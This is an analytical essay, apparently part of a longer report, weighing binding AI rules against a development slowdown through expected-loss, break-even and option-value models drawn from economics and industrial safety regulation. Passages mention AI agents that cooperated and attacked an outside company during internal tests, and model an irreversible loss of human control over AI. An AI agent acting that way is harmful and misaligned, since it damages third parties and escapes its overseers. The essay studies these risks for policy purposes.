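| Political manipulation | Opinion shifts of 1 point (covert) to 21 points (open) | Eight weeks; one conversation | Good on opinions; weak on elections |
| Concentration of power | 18% for a catastrophic outcome; 25% that two large democracies fail if AI progress is rapid | Five years; by 2040 | Weak: hard to isolate AI's part, and recovery is uncertain |

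## When expected harm justifies a binding rule

A simple formula expresses premise 4 of the argument. Suppose a measure costs C a year and lowers the yearly probability of some harm from p₀ to p₁, and the harm would cause a loss L. The measure passes if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C.

Only the fall in probability counts. A law that leaves a 10% risk at 10% has no benefit, however terrible the harm. (A measure can also pass by making the harm smaller, in which case the benefit is the probability times the fall in L.)

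Regulators usually know the cost of a rule much better than the probability of a disaster, so they often calculate the break-even probability, at which the rule's expected benefit equals its cost. If a measure costs C and removes a share r of the risk of a loss L, its break-even probability is C / (r × L). The US Department of Homeland Security has used break-even analysis for much of its major counter-terrorism rulemaking, according to the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018).

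In *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, LaTourrette and Willis (2007) analyzed a real proposal to require better identity documents at US land borders. Using an insurance model covering thousands of possible attacks, they estimated the expected loss from terrorism at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year. The rule would pay for itself if it cut the risk by 7% to 13%. If the true expected loss were half the estimate, the required reduction would double. LaTourrette and Willis stress that the method can't determine whether a rule will achieve the reduction it needs.

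An analyst should look at the total risk rather than one scenario, because a rule can move risk without reducing it. Terrorists who find one target well guarded may attack another. Likewise, a rule that drives a would-be bioterrorist from one company's model to a rival's has little benefit, even if the first company's record improves.

### How regulators value deaths

To count deaths and property damage in the same total, regulators use the "value of a statistical life", which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation currently uses that figure in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026), up from $9.1 million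 for 2012.

The practice is contested. GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) reports that by January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency had stopped putting a dollar value on the health harms of fine particles and ozone. Preventing deaths that have no dollar value adds nothing to the benefit side of the test, so a rule that prevents them looks worse than it is. The Consumer Product Safety Commission once proposed to count a child's death at twice the adult value, according to a Federal Register notice (2026).

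Nationality makes a larger difference. Viscusi (2023) found in *The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card* that the United States had 17% of the world's Covid deaths but 43% of their total monetary cost. An American death therefore counted nearly four times as much as the average death elsewhere. Few epidemics would stay in one country, so an analyst of engineered epidemics has to decide whether to accept that ratio.

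### A worked example without extinction

Suppose that the probability of extinction is zero. Every other number in this example is an assumption too, chosen to be easy to follow.

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a cyberattack or agent accident | 2% |
| Damage it would do | $500 billion |
| Yearly chance of an event that kills many people | 1% |
| Deaths | 100,000 |
| Value of preventing each death | $13 million |
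| Share of both risks that a measure removes | Half |
| Yearly cost of a binding rule | $3 billion |
| Yearly cost of a slowdown | $150 billion |

The first harm has an expected loss of 2% × $500 billion, or $10 billion a year. The second has an expected loss of 1% × 100,000 × $13 million, or $13 billion a year. Halving the combined $23 billion is worth $11.5 billion a year. The rule's benefit is almost four times its cost, while the slowdown costs about 13 times as much as it is worth.

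The value placed on each death hardly affects this result. The official value of $14.2 million per death would raise the benefit to $12.1 billion. If the deaths were spread around the world and valued at the average that Viscusi's figures imply, the benefit would fall to about $7.5 billion, but the rule would still pass.

The assumption that a measure halves the risk matters more. The $3 billion rule breaks even when it removes 13% of the risk. In the 2025 biosecurity survey, experts expected stronger model safeguards and mandatory DNA screening to remove about two-thirds of the risk of a major epidemic, so 13% is a low threshold for a rule of that kind. A rule that only requires companies to publish documents may not reach it.

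### What it takes for a slowdown to pass

The result changes if AI might also cause a disaster on the scale of Covid-19. In autumn 2020, the economists Cutler and Summers estimated the pandemic's cost to the United States at about $16 trillion in *Appendix to "The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus"*. They counted $7.6 trillion in lost output, $4.4 trillion for 625,000 deaths, $2.6 trillion for lasting illness and $1.6 trillion for anxiety and depression.

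The $16 trillion total was a forecast, and parts of it have proved inaccurate. The American economy recovered faster than the official projections used in the forecast. But the forecast also valued each death at only $7 million, about half the current figure, and more people died than it predicted. Viscusi put the American cost of Covid deaths alone at $12.7 trillion by the start of 2023. The total still looks like the right order of magnitude, and may be low.

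If we again assume a probability, this time a 2% chance of such a disaster each year, the expected loss is $320 billion a year. Halving that chance is worth $160 billion, so the slowdown's benefit exceeds its cost by $10 billion before counting the two smaller harms.

The next table gives the break-even probabilities for both measures, still assuming each halves the risk. The last row uses Viscusi's estimate of the worldwide cost of Covid deaths.

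| Loss if the disaster happens | Break-even yearly chance for a $3 billion rule | Break-even yearly chance for a $150 billion slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | 1.2% | 60% |
| $1.3 trillion (100,000 deaths) | 0.5% | 23% |
| $16 trillion | 0.04% | 1.9% |
| $29.4 trillion | 0.02% | 1.0% |

Amodei's botnet belongs in the first row. If it would do $500 billion of damage, a few percent chance of it happening would justify a rule that halves the risk, but justifying the slowdown would take a 60% chance. The botnet is therefore a much better argument for his embedded evaluators than for slower progress.

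The case for a slowdown depends on the bottom two rows, where the evidence is thin. By the median estimates in the biosecurity survey, AI that matched top virologists would add about 1.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills over 100,000 people, and many of those epidemics would be smaller than Covid. A yearly chance of 1.9% is more pessimistic than that. The 1.0% in the last row is closer to the survey's estimate, but anyone who counts losses worldwide must also count what a slowdown would cost people worldwide.

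If a slowdown is added to the cheaper rule, its extra benefit also has to exceed its extra cost. LaTourrette and Willis make this comparison starting from whatever measures are already in place. With all three harms included, the expected loss is $343 billion a year. If the $3 billion rule halves this, $171.5 billion remains. A slowdown that halves the remainder saves about $86 billion, well short of its $150 billion cost. To cover that cost, it would have to remove about 87% of the remaining expected loss. Effective rules therefore weaken the case for a slowdown, and its supporters need to argue that rules would miss most of the danger.

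All these figures assume that a year of slower progress prevents harm. If it only delays the harm, most of the benefit disappears unless people learn something useful in the meantime.

### What other industries tolerate

Some regulators also set limits on risk that apply almost regardless of the benefits. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains why in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. A pure cost-benefit test sets no upper limit on risk, and HSE believes society regards some risks as unacceptable whatever their benefits. It sets the limit at a yearly chance of death of about 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. Below 1 in a million, it regards a risk as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, people tolerate the risk for its benefits, provided companies keep it as low as reasonably practicable.

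HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It considers an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The limit comes from a study of the chemical and fuel installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the limit may not be valid for very different dangers, such as a burst dam, so it would apply only roughly to AI.

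Even when extended roughly, the two kinds of limit lead to opposite conclusions about the assumed 1% annual chance of 100,000 deaths. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, which is an individual risk of 1 in 8 million across eight billion people and is broadly acceptable. For a single event, HSE's inspectors have assumed that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the death toll. The limit for 100,000 deaths would then be 1 in 10 million a year, and the assumed risk is 100,000 times higher.

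That comparison is somewhat unfair to AI, since the British limit covers one site and the 1% covers every AI system in the world. A country with 1,000 industrial sites exactly at the limit would expect a 50-death accident every five years. But there are far fewer than 100,000 frontier models, so if the risk were divided among them, each model's share would still not fall below the limit.

Between the limits, British practice weights the expected-loss test towards safety. A company must adopt a reasonable precaution unless its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, was written for inspectors of major-hazard sites and mentions a suggested ceiling of ten times the benefit. Without a Covid-scale disaster, the slowdown in the worked example costs 13 times its benefit, so it fails the test even with that generous ceiling.

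#### Nuclear power

American nuclear regulators made binding rules long before they had numerical limits. Until 1975 there was no method for estimating the overall safety of a light-water reactor, the type used in American power stations. Regulators relied on pessimistic assumptions and several layers of protection, and did not directly address the question "how safe is safe enough?", according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. This is a useful precedent for AI, where forecasters also lack a reliable way to estimate risk. Regulators can require containment and backup systems without first agreeing on the odds of an accident.

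The NRC developed numerical safety goals after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Its advisory committee proposed trial limits in 1980, and the commission adopted its final goals in 1986. For people who live near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents, and NRC policy sets the same ratio for cancer. Core damage should happen no more than about once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. The goals are a policy statement and are not directly binding, but they have influenced binding rules.

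The committee's 1980 proposal included two ideas that bear on AI. One was to compare nuclear power with coal, its main competitor. The committee estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, and proposed that a nuclear plant should cause at most 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output. Regulators of frontier models have no rival technology with a known death toll to compare them with.

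The other idea was to give extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, using a "risk aversion coefficient" of 1.2. If the coefficient is applied as an exponent, 100,000 deaths count as a million. The benefit of halving the two smaller harms in the worked example would then rise from $11.5 billion to $70 billion, still less than half the cost of the slowdown. British inspectors moved away from this kind of weighting after researchers questioned it.

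#### Aviation

Aircraft makers face much stricter targets. Under US Federal Aviation Administration guidance (*AC 25.1309-1B*), a failure that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, should have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. The figure is one in 10 million for a failure that would seriously injure or kill a few people other than the crew, and one in 100,000 for a failure that significantly reduces safety margins. The permitted probability thus falls a hundredfold with each step up in severity.

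The FAA treats these numbers as a supplement to engineering judgement. It also requires designers to assume that any single component can fail during a flight, however improbable the failure, and to ensure that the result would not be catastrophic. This requirement would be easier to adapt to AI than the one-in-a-billion figure, because applying it doesn't require estimating a probability. A law could require a company to show that AI agents would stay contained if any one barrier around them failed.

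#### A limit for AI

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) offers the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation as "a very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species. He assumes about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights.

The figure does not apply directly to lesser harms. Price argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more unlikely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it, so the limit for a recoverable disaster should be looser. He also does not specify what corresponds to a flight for AI. So many people use AI that a limit of one in 10 million per conversation would allow many disasters a day. A limit of one in 10 million per year would be stricter than almost any limit on industry.

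### When nobody knows the probability

Price's limit is of little use to a regulator who cannot tell whether AI meets it. Sunstein (2014), who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, discusses the difference between risk, where the odds can be measured, and uncertainty, where they cannot. Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) describes uncertainty about disasters as a major blind spot of cost-benefit analysis and notes that decision science has no agreed way to deal with it.

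Sunstein favours break-even analysis where regulators cannot put a number on the benefits. He judges whether the break-even value is plausible by comparing it with benefits that have a price, and suggests the value of a life as an upper bound for harms short of death. *Uneasy Case for Breakeven Analysis* is more sceptical of the method and points out that his enthusiasm for it goes beyond official US policy. Sunstein's benchmark suits an injury but helps little with a harm like the concentration of political power, which has no obvious price and affects everyone.

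In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein also proposed a "catastrophic harm precautionary principle", under which regulators should take special measures against a potential catastrophe even when they cannot reliably judge its probability. He thought regulators should still consider the burden of the precautions and the new dangers these might create, so the principle supports a rule that imposes little burden more readily than a slowdown.

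Under maximin, a stricter approach, a decision-maker ignores probabilities and chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The law professor Tokson (2024) recommends it for AI in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*. The computer scientists who write the newsletter AI Snake Oil hold that the state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate a large part of existing law, and that governments already act on climate change and pandemics without precise odds.

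His reply rebuts the claim that uncertainty alone rules out regulation. But his positive case is less useful to someone who doubts extinction, because much of his evidence for a serious risk is a survey in which most AI experts put the probability of extinction, or something equivalent, at 10% or more.

Maximin is also a much weaker reason to restrict AI if extinction is not a possible outcome. Hardly any outcome is worse than extinction, so if one policy risks it and another does not, maximin favours the second. When every disaster is recoverable, the worst results of acting and of not acting may be about equally bad. Suppose the worst result of unrestrained AI is an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, and the worst result of a slowdown is a delay to a drug that would have saved 200,000. Maximin then rules out the slowdown, even if the epidemic is quite likely and the drug is unlikely to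 succeed.

The standard objection to precaution is that giving up benefits can also be catastrophic, so a principle that forbids every possible catastrophe forbids both taking precautions and not taking them. Sunstein himself makes this objection against stronger versions of the principle. Tokson accepts that regulation would be unjustified if the benefits it blocked probably outweighed the harms. The objection is serious for a slowdown, which would delay good uses of AI along with bad ones. It matters much less for a duty to report incidents, because the worst likely result is some wasted money.

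The economist Martin Weitzman reached a precautionary conclusion about climate change while still using probabilities. He considered "fat tails", in which the probability of a loss falls only slowly as the loss gets larger. Suppose the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss is 1%, that of a $10 trillion loss is 0.1%, and that of a $100 trillion loss is 0.01%. Each adds $10 billion to the expected yearly loss, and the total keeps growing if the pattern continues to larger losses. Weitzman showed that with a fat enough tail the expected loss has no finite limit, so the decision depends mainly on the extreme outcomes.

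Setting the probability of extinction to zero removes the extreme end of the distribution of harms, which makes the total expected harm finite. The largest remaining disasters can still make up most of that total. In the worked example, the Covid-scale disaster accounts for $320 billion of the $343 billion.

### Pascal's mugging

When extreme outcomes dominate a calculation of expected harm, the calculation is open to an objection called "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people if he does not get it. He is almost certainly lying, but he can always name a number large enough to outweigh the doubt. A person who simply multiplies probabilities by stakes has to pay. Critics say that arguments from AI extinction work the same way, with tiny probabilities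 and vast stakes.

The objection does not apply to a 2% yearly chance of $500 billion in damage. That is roughly an 18% chance over a decade, and insurers and finance ministries plan for less likely events. The size of the loss is also limited, so a supporter of regulation can't make up for a weak argument by imagining a bigger disaster. If a sceptic halves both probabilities in the original two-harm example, the benefit falls to $5.75 billion, which still exceeds the rule's $3 billion cost.

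But even when harm is moderately likely, a measure may be unlikely to prevent it. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening in a given year and a rule has a 1% chance of stopping it, the rule has a 1 in 5,000 chance of preventing a disaster that year. For a $500 billion loss, that is worth $100 million a year. A rule costing less could be justified, but its supporters would be relying on a small and very uncertain probability.

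The objection has more force against a slowdown whose benefits come mostly from preventing the largest disasters. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median 0.73% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. That is about a 1 in 4,000 chance each year, or at least 200,000 expected deaths a year. Even if each death is valued at only $5 million, the expected loss is about $1 trillion a year, and a $150 billion slowdown would pass a cost-benefit test if it removed 15% of that loss. People who consider extinction very unlikely could therefore justify a slowdown from their own forecasts, but their case would depend on an event they also consider very unlikely.

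A probability of 1 in 4,000 is still far larger than anything in Yudkowsky's story. It implies a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 38,000 for the average person, which is in the range where HSE expects companies to keep reducing a risk. But nobody can measure a probability this small for an event that has never happened. If the true probability is a tenth as large, the expected loss is about $100 billion a year, and a $150 billion slowdown would cost more than it saves even if it removed the risk completely. The $3 billion rule would need to remove only 3% of the risk to justify its cost.

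## When waiting is worth its price

A slowdown that only postpones a disaster achieves little. At a discount rate of 4% a year, delaying a $500 billion loss by one year is worth about $19 billion if the loss is sure to happen, and about $2 billion if it has a 10% chance of happening. Waiting is worth more if people learn something in the meantime and then choose differently. Economists call the gain from delaying an irreversible choice until one knows more "option value". Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed the idea in 1974 for decisions such as whether to build on a wilderness, and Claude Henry developed it independently the same year.

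### A two-period example

Suppose that a technology yields 10 in each of two periods but has a 10% chance of being dangerous.

| Choice | Harm if the technology is dangerous | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 150, irreversible | 5 |
| Wait one period and learn the truth | None | 9 |
| Wait one period and learn nothing | None, because nobody deploys | 0 |
| Deploy now and withdraw if harmful | 75 in the first period | 11.5 |
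| Deploy now and withdraw if harmful | 15 in the first period | 17.5 |

Deploying now brings in 20 and carries an expected loss of 10% × 150 = 15, which leaves 5. If society waits and learns the truth, it deploys only in the 90% of cases where the technology is safe. It then earns 10 in the one remaining period, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The option value is the difference, 9 − 5 = 4.

If society learns nothing by waiting, it faces the same risk with only one period of benefits left. Deploying then would yield 10 − 15 = −5, so the best choice is never to deploy, and society loses the 5 it could have gained by deploying immediately.

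In the last two rows, the harm is spread over time and society can stop after one period. With a harm of 15 a period, the first period is worth 10 − 1.5 = 8.5 and the second is worth 9, because society keeps using the technology only if it is safe. The smaller harm explains part of this result, but reversibility also matters by itself. A harm of 75 a period adds up to the original 150 if society can't stop it, but if society can stop after the first period, deploying now is still better than waiting. Waiting is therefore better only if the harm is irreversible and society learns about the risk in the meantime.

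The research done during the wait also has to be fairly good. Each dangerous technology deployed after the wait causes a net loss of 140, so waiting is better than deploying immediately only if research catches at least 71% of the dangerous cases. A year of weak testing could be worse than no delay.

Harm can be irreversible without causing extinction. The deaths from Covid-19 are permanent, even though humanity recovered. Some decisions about AI are also hard to reverse. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. The option-value argument for waiting therefore applies to the risk of an engineered epidemic, even for someone who expects humanity to survive. It is weaker for fraud or a short internet outage, where repair and compensation undo much of the damage.

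### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman apply this reasoning to an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If it happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. A sector should adopt the new technology when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) − (α − δ)Q_N / (ρ − g_N)].

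The left side is today's gain. Q_O and Q_N are the qualities of the old and new technologies, which grow at rates g_O and g_N, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck with the new technology. It depends on the current probability μ that a disaster is coming, the rate λ at which it would arrive, the chance η that the sector cannot switch back, the damage δ, and the discount rate ρ.

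Both conditions from the two-period example appear here. If every sector can switch back, η and the right side are both zero, so society should adopt the technology as soon as it is better than the old one. Learning enters through μ, which falls with each year without a disaster. In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20% and would be about 8% after 20 such years.

In that example, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. The model produces these long delays without involving extinction. Acemoglu and Lensman measure damage in lost goods, and the harms they have in mind include mass unemployment, disinformation and cyberattacks.

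But the equations suit lesser disasters better than the numbers do. The 20% comes from doubling the median answer in a survey about existential risk. Replacing it with 5% and changing nothing else shortens the 40 and 60 years to about 24 and 35. The assumed damage is also very large, at one to five times a sector's output every year, with half of the affected sectors unable to escape. If the disaster struck after every sector had adopted the technology, the yearly damage would exceed the economy's total output.

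A $500 billion cyberattack, by contrast, is about half a percent of one year's world output. When the damage in a sector is smaller than what the technology produces there, Acemoglu and Lensman still favour gradual adoption, but their best-known result reverses, and adoption should be faster when the technology improves faster. A person who expects only moderate damage therefore cannot use the model to argue that rapid AI progress is a reason to slow down.

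They also consider a narrower measure, a "regulatory sandbox" that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and allows it in the others. They note that if regulation can prevent misuse, faster adoption may become the best policy.

### Learning by use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that many harms are discovered only when people use it. In his two-period model, the chance of noticing a real harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so society learns nothing if no one adopts it.

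If adoption is reversible, adopting everywhere at once is worth

b − μd + β(1 − μ)b,

where b is the benefit per period, d the damage per period if AI is harmful, μ the probability that it is, and β a discount factor that makes later benefits count for less. Society gets the benefit and the expected damage in the first period, then continues only if no harm has appeared. With a benefit of 10, damage of 75, a 10% chance of harm and no discounting, this gives the 11.5 in the table above.

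If the chance of harm rises to 20%, the first period loses 5 on average, so a cautious regulator would refuse the technology. But the second period is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, for a total of 3. Society should accept the expected loss at first because using the technology is the only way to find out whether it is safe.

If adoption can't be reversed, there is again a reason for caution, but a weaker one. Suppose that the chance of harm is again 10% and that nobody can withdraw AI from the places that have adopted it. In Gans's model, the best plan is to launch in about 70% of places, then in the rest a period later if no harm appears. This plan is worth 5.6, only slightly more than the 5 from launching everywhere at once, whereas learning whether AI is harmful without having to use it would be worth 9. Most of the option value therefore disappears when people can learn about the harm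 only by using AI.

Gans's argument does not depend on extinction, and his examples are ordinary. For example, a laboratory test could show that generative AI makes students' work harder to assess, but not how schools and students would adapt over several years. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends small experiments instead of a pause, so that harms appear while people can still limit them. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a similar compromise in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. A regulator first decides whether to release an algorithm immediately or test it in a sandbox, then uses the test results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. They find that a tax on harm cannot replace this procedure, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe their beliefs.

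Gans's objection is stronger for some harms than for others. Severe job loss fits his model well, because nobody can measure it in a laboratory and governments can respond as it develops. The model is less suited to an AI-assisted epidemic, because the epidemic itself might be the first clear sign of the danger. Researchers can also learn about that danger without waiting for an epidemic, as the trial with 153 novices showed.

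Agent accidents fall in between. OpenAI learned of its agents' cooperation during internal tests, so discovering the problem did not require a public release. But the agents attacked an outside company during those tests, so pausing deployment would not have prevented the damage.

### Speed limits

Since people learn about a technology both as time passes and by using it, a regulator needs a rule that works whichever matters more. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for such a rule in *Technology Speed Limits*. In each period of their model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it cannot scale back down later. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it may ignore some of the harm to others or capture too much of the gain.

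The regulator first works out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology, by maximising

E[Σ βᵗ⁻¹ V(μₜ, ℓₜ)], with ℓₜ ≥ ℓₜ₋₁.

Here ℓₜ is the scale of the technology at time t, μₜ is the current belief about whether it is beneficial, and V is the payoff to society. The regulator then makes this path a cap, which moves as new evidence arrives. Under the cap, the firm may scale up as slowly as it likes.

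Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no tax or other rule offers a better worst-case guarantee across all the ways the firm might learn and all the biases of this kind it might have. Roughly, this is because a firm that stays below the cap usually has a reason, such as private evidence of danger, and its caution helps society too. They also prove that, among rules with this guarantee, the moving cap is the only one that the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway.

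The model covers any harm that grows with scale, so it applies to recoverable damage. But the theorem describes the form of the rule, not how strict it should be. If the likely harm is small and people learn a lot from use, the best cap may be so high that it hardly slows anyone. The model also assumes irreversibility, so it cannot be used to determine whether a particular harm is irreversible. And it treats scale as a single quantity that a regulator can observe, which is a strong assumption for AI.

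Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the model to a case in which people can also use the time to make a dangerous technology safe. They assume that the technology gets harder to make safe as it scales up. Waiting then has value even if nobody learns anything about the size of the danger, because engineers and legislators can reduce it.

### How productive is safety research?

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, focuses on that last reason for delay. The disaster he models, an irreversible loss of human control over AI, is close to extinction. He takes his starting risk, 75% over an 18-month period of rapid progress, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Few people who doubt extinction would accept that number, but they can still use the model's structure.

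Gan separates two sources of danger. One builds up with every month that a model of a given ability is in use. The other comes with each step to a more capable model, however long the step takes. A slowdown stretches the same steps over more months, so if nobody did any safety research it would raise the total risk. Delay helps only because researchers can use it to build knowledge that makes later models safer. If H is the danger accumulated over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is

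P = 1 − e^(−H).

Gan asks whether a regulator can promise to limit both monthly risk and delay. In his scenario, the most capable model would pose about 57 times the permitted risk without any protection, so safety research would have to halve the risk almost six times. Even if the company devotes all its compute to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. The scenario allows 30 months, made up of 18 at full speed and 12 of delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

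If safety research is about a fifth more productive than that minimum, a company that first does only safety work and then resumes development can cut the risk from 75% to 8%. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so the 8% illustrates the model and is not a forecast.

In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers a company that moves compute from serving customers to safety and leaves capability research alone. New capabilities still arrive on their original dates, but the risk falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. In the main scenario, the resulting risk is within one percentage point of the risk under the best tested policy that also slows capability research. A rule that set a minimum share of compute for safety could therefore achieve nearly everything that a mild slowdown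 would. Slowing capability research matters more when the regulator is willing to take more compute from customers.

The cumulative risk roughly halves in both of those cases. If it also halved for someone who starts with an estimate of 2%, it would fall to about 1%, and customers would give up as much as in the other two cases.

### What the time could buy

A slowdown has to allow the work that justifies it. Supporters usually mention alignment research, practical defences, and laws and institutions. The introduction to Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self-improvement* gives better security at biological laboratories as an example of a practical defence. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes an AI Futures Project proposal for a verified slowdown by the United States and China, which would also give governments more time to deal with job loss and concentrated power.

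Alignment research is most directly relevant to accidents involving AI agents. Researchers need access to capable models and a lot of compute, especially if they use AI to do some of the research, so a ban on all advanced AI work would stop much of the research it was meant to allow time for. There is a stronger case for a slowdown that restricts capability research and lets safety research continue.

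Slower progress would give hospitals and city halls more time to install defences before the next generation of models arrives, but it would not remove the models that already exist. It would also come too late to keep AI from matching top virologists at troubleshooting experiments, a capability that experts in the 2025 biosecurity survey expected to raise the risk of an epidemic. Model safeguards and screening of DNA orders could still reduce that risk, and governments can require both however fast AI advances.

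Job loss differs from the other harms because a slower pace helps even if nobody learns anything in the extra time. If AI displaces 10% of workers over 20 years instead of 10, more of them can retire or retrain before they lose their jobs. But a limit on frontier training may not slow job loss, since firms could keep replacing workers with existing models.

Extra time is least certain to help with laws and institutions. Legislators may use an extra year to write a better law, or they may feel less urgency and do nothing. The time is more likely to help if the law that slows AI also creates the evaluators and reporting duties that the delay is meant to allow time for.

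The measures now under discussion would also delay AI less than their names suggest. In his November legislative outline, Amodei proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland, who belongs to the AI Futures Project, wants a much longer slowdown, and his estimates come from a model with very uncertain inputs. By the same model, the 14-day waiting period Anthropic is trying would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively, if the company always kept to it. Delaying a single large training run by six weeks would gain only two or three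 days, because research continues in the meantime.

A few months might be enough to fix a known weakness in how companies isolate their agents, but is unlikely to be enough for a new regulator to hire its staff.

### Was 2023 too early?

Amodei judges delay by how much researchers can learn from the models they have. He saw little point in slowing down in 2023 because, he writes, studying the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". In the two-period example, waiting would have been worth 0 in 2023 and is worth something closer to 9 now.

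In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues only for slowing AI development and still calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland disagrees and wants a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China.

On alignment, the evidence favours Amodei. Researchers learned things from the July attack about how agents cooperate that they could not have learned from any 2023 model. But his argument also partly supports Gans's, because researchers would not have these agents to study if developers had paused.

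His argument is much weaker for defences and institutions. The 2023 open letter called for time to develop shared safety protocols, as well as to study models. Companies and independent experts would write the protocols, and outside experts would audit them. Screening rules for synthetic DNA did not have to wait for capable agents either. Companies could have spent six months in 2023 setting up the kind of outside scrutiny that Anthropic began only in autumn 2026. They might not have done so, however, and they could have done it without slowing down.

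The reasoning could also justify putting off a slowdown forever. If better models always make safety research more productive, researchers will learn even more from the models of 2028. But later research, however productive, cannot protect anyone from models that companies have already built and used, a point made in Gan's first paper. The right time to slow down therefore depends on how close the danger is as well as on how much there is to learn. If Amodei's botnet forecast is correct, now is a good time to slow down. Anyone who doubts the forecast has more reason to keep that option open than to use it now.

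His estimate of the benefit is just as imprecise. He expects that an extra year or two would "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong, but he doesn't say how fast research would reduce it. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, because he wants high confidence that superintelligent AI is safe. A year or two might be enough for someone who only wants to make a serious accident less likely.

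### Carlsmith's test

Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) offers a way to decide how long a slowdown should last. Carlsmith is a philosopher who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself. He takes seriously the risk of losing control of AI in a way that could kill everyone, and asks when restraint would help. He first considers an ideal world where every country complies and the slowdown ends at the right time.

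Delay still postpones the benefits of superintelligence. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1%. Suppose safe superintelligence would eliminate both. Another year of delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than a threshold of between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations receive. The decision therefore depends on how fast the risk falls, rather than how high it is. Carlsmith thinks research could easily lower the risk this fast for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

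A person who considers extinction very unlikely has less reason to accept a long delay. The median sceptic in the 2023 study of disagreements put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%. A risk that small can fall by 0.1 percentage points only once, so it cannot justify several years of delay. Carlsmith himself criticises advocates who would accept restraint for a risk of 1% or less without asking how quickly research reduces that risk.

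We can adapt the test to recoverable disasters by comparing the lives saved by a delay with the lives lost because of it. Someone who doubts that AI will kill everyone may also doubt that it will abolish death, so we assume here that it would prevent only 1% of deaths. Each year of delay would then mean 600,000 deaths that AI could have prevented. Righetti estimates that AI assistance raises expected deaths from bioterrorism by 12,000 a year. Even if a one-year delay let society permanently remove that added risk, it would take 50 years to save 600,000 lives.

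The case for a slowdown is much stronger if the danger includes disasters that kill a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters' estimate for such disasters implies at least 200,000 expected deaths a year, and a one-year delay that removed the danger would make up for the harm it caused in about three years. The case is also stronger if medical research can continue with existing models during the slowdown. But for epidemics on the scale that Righetti considers, targeted precautions look far better than a general delay.

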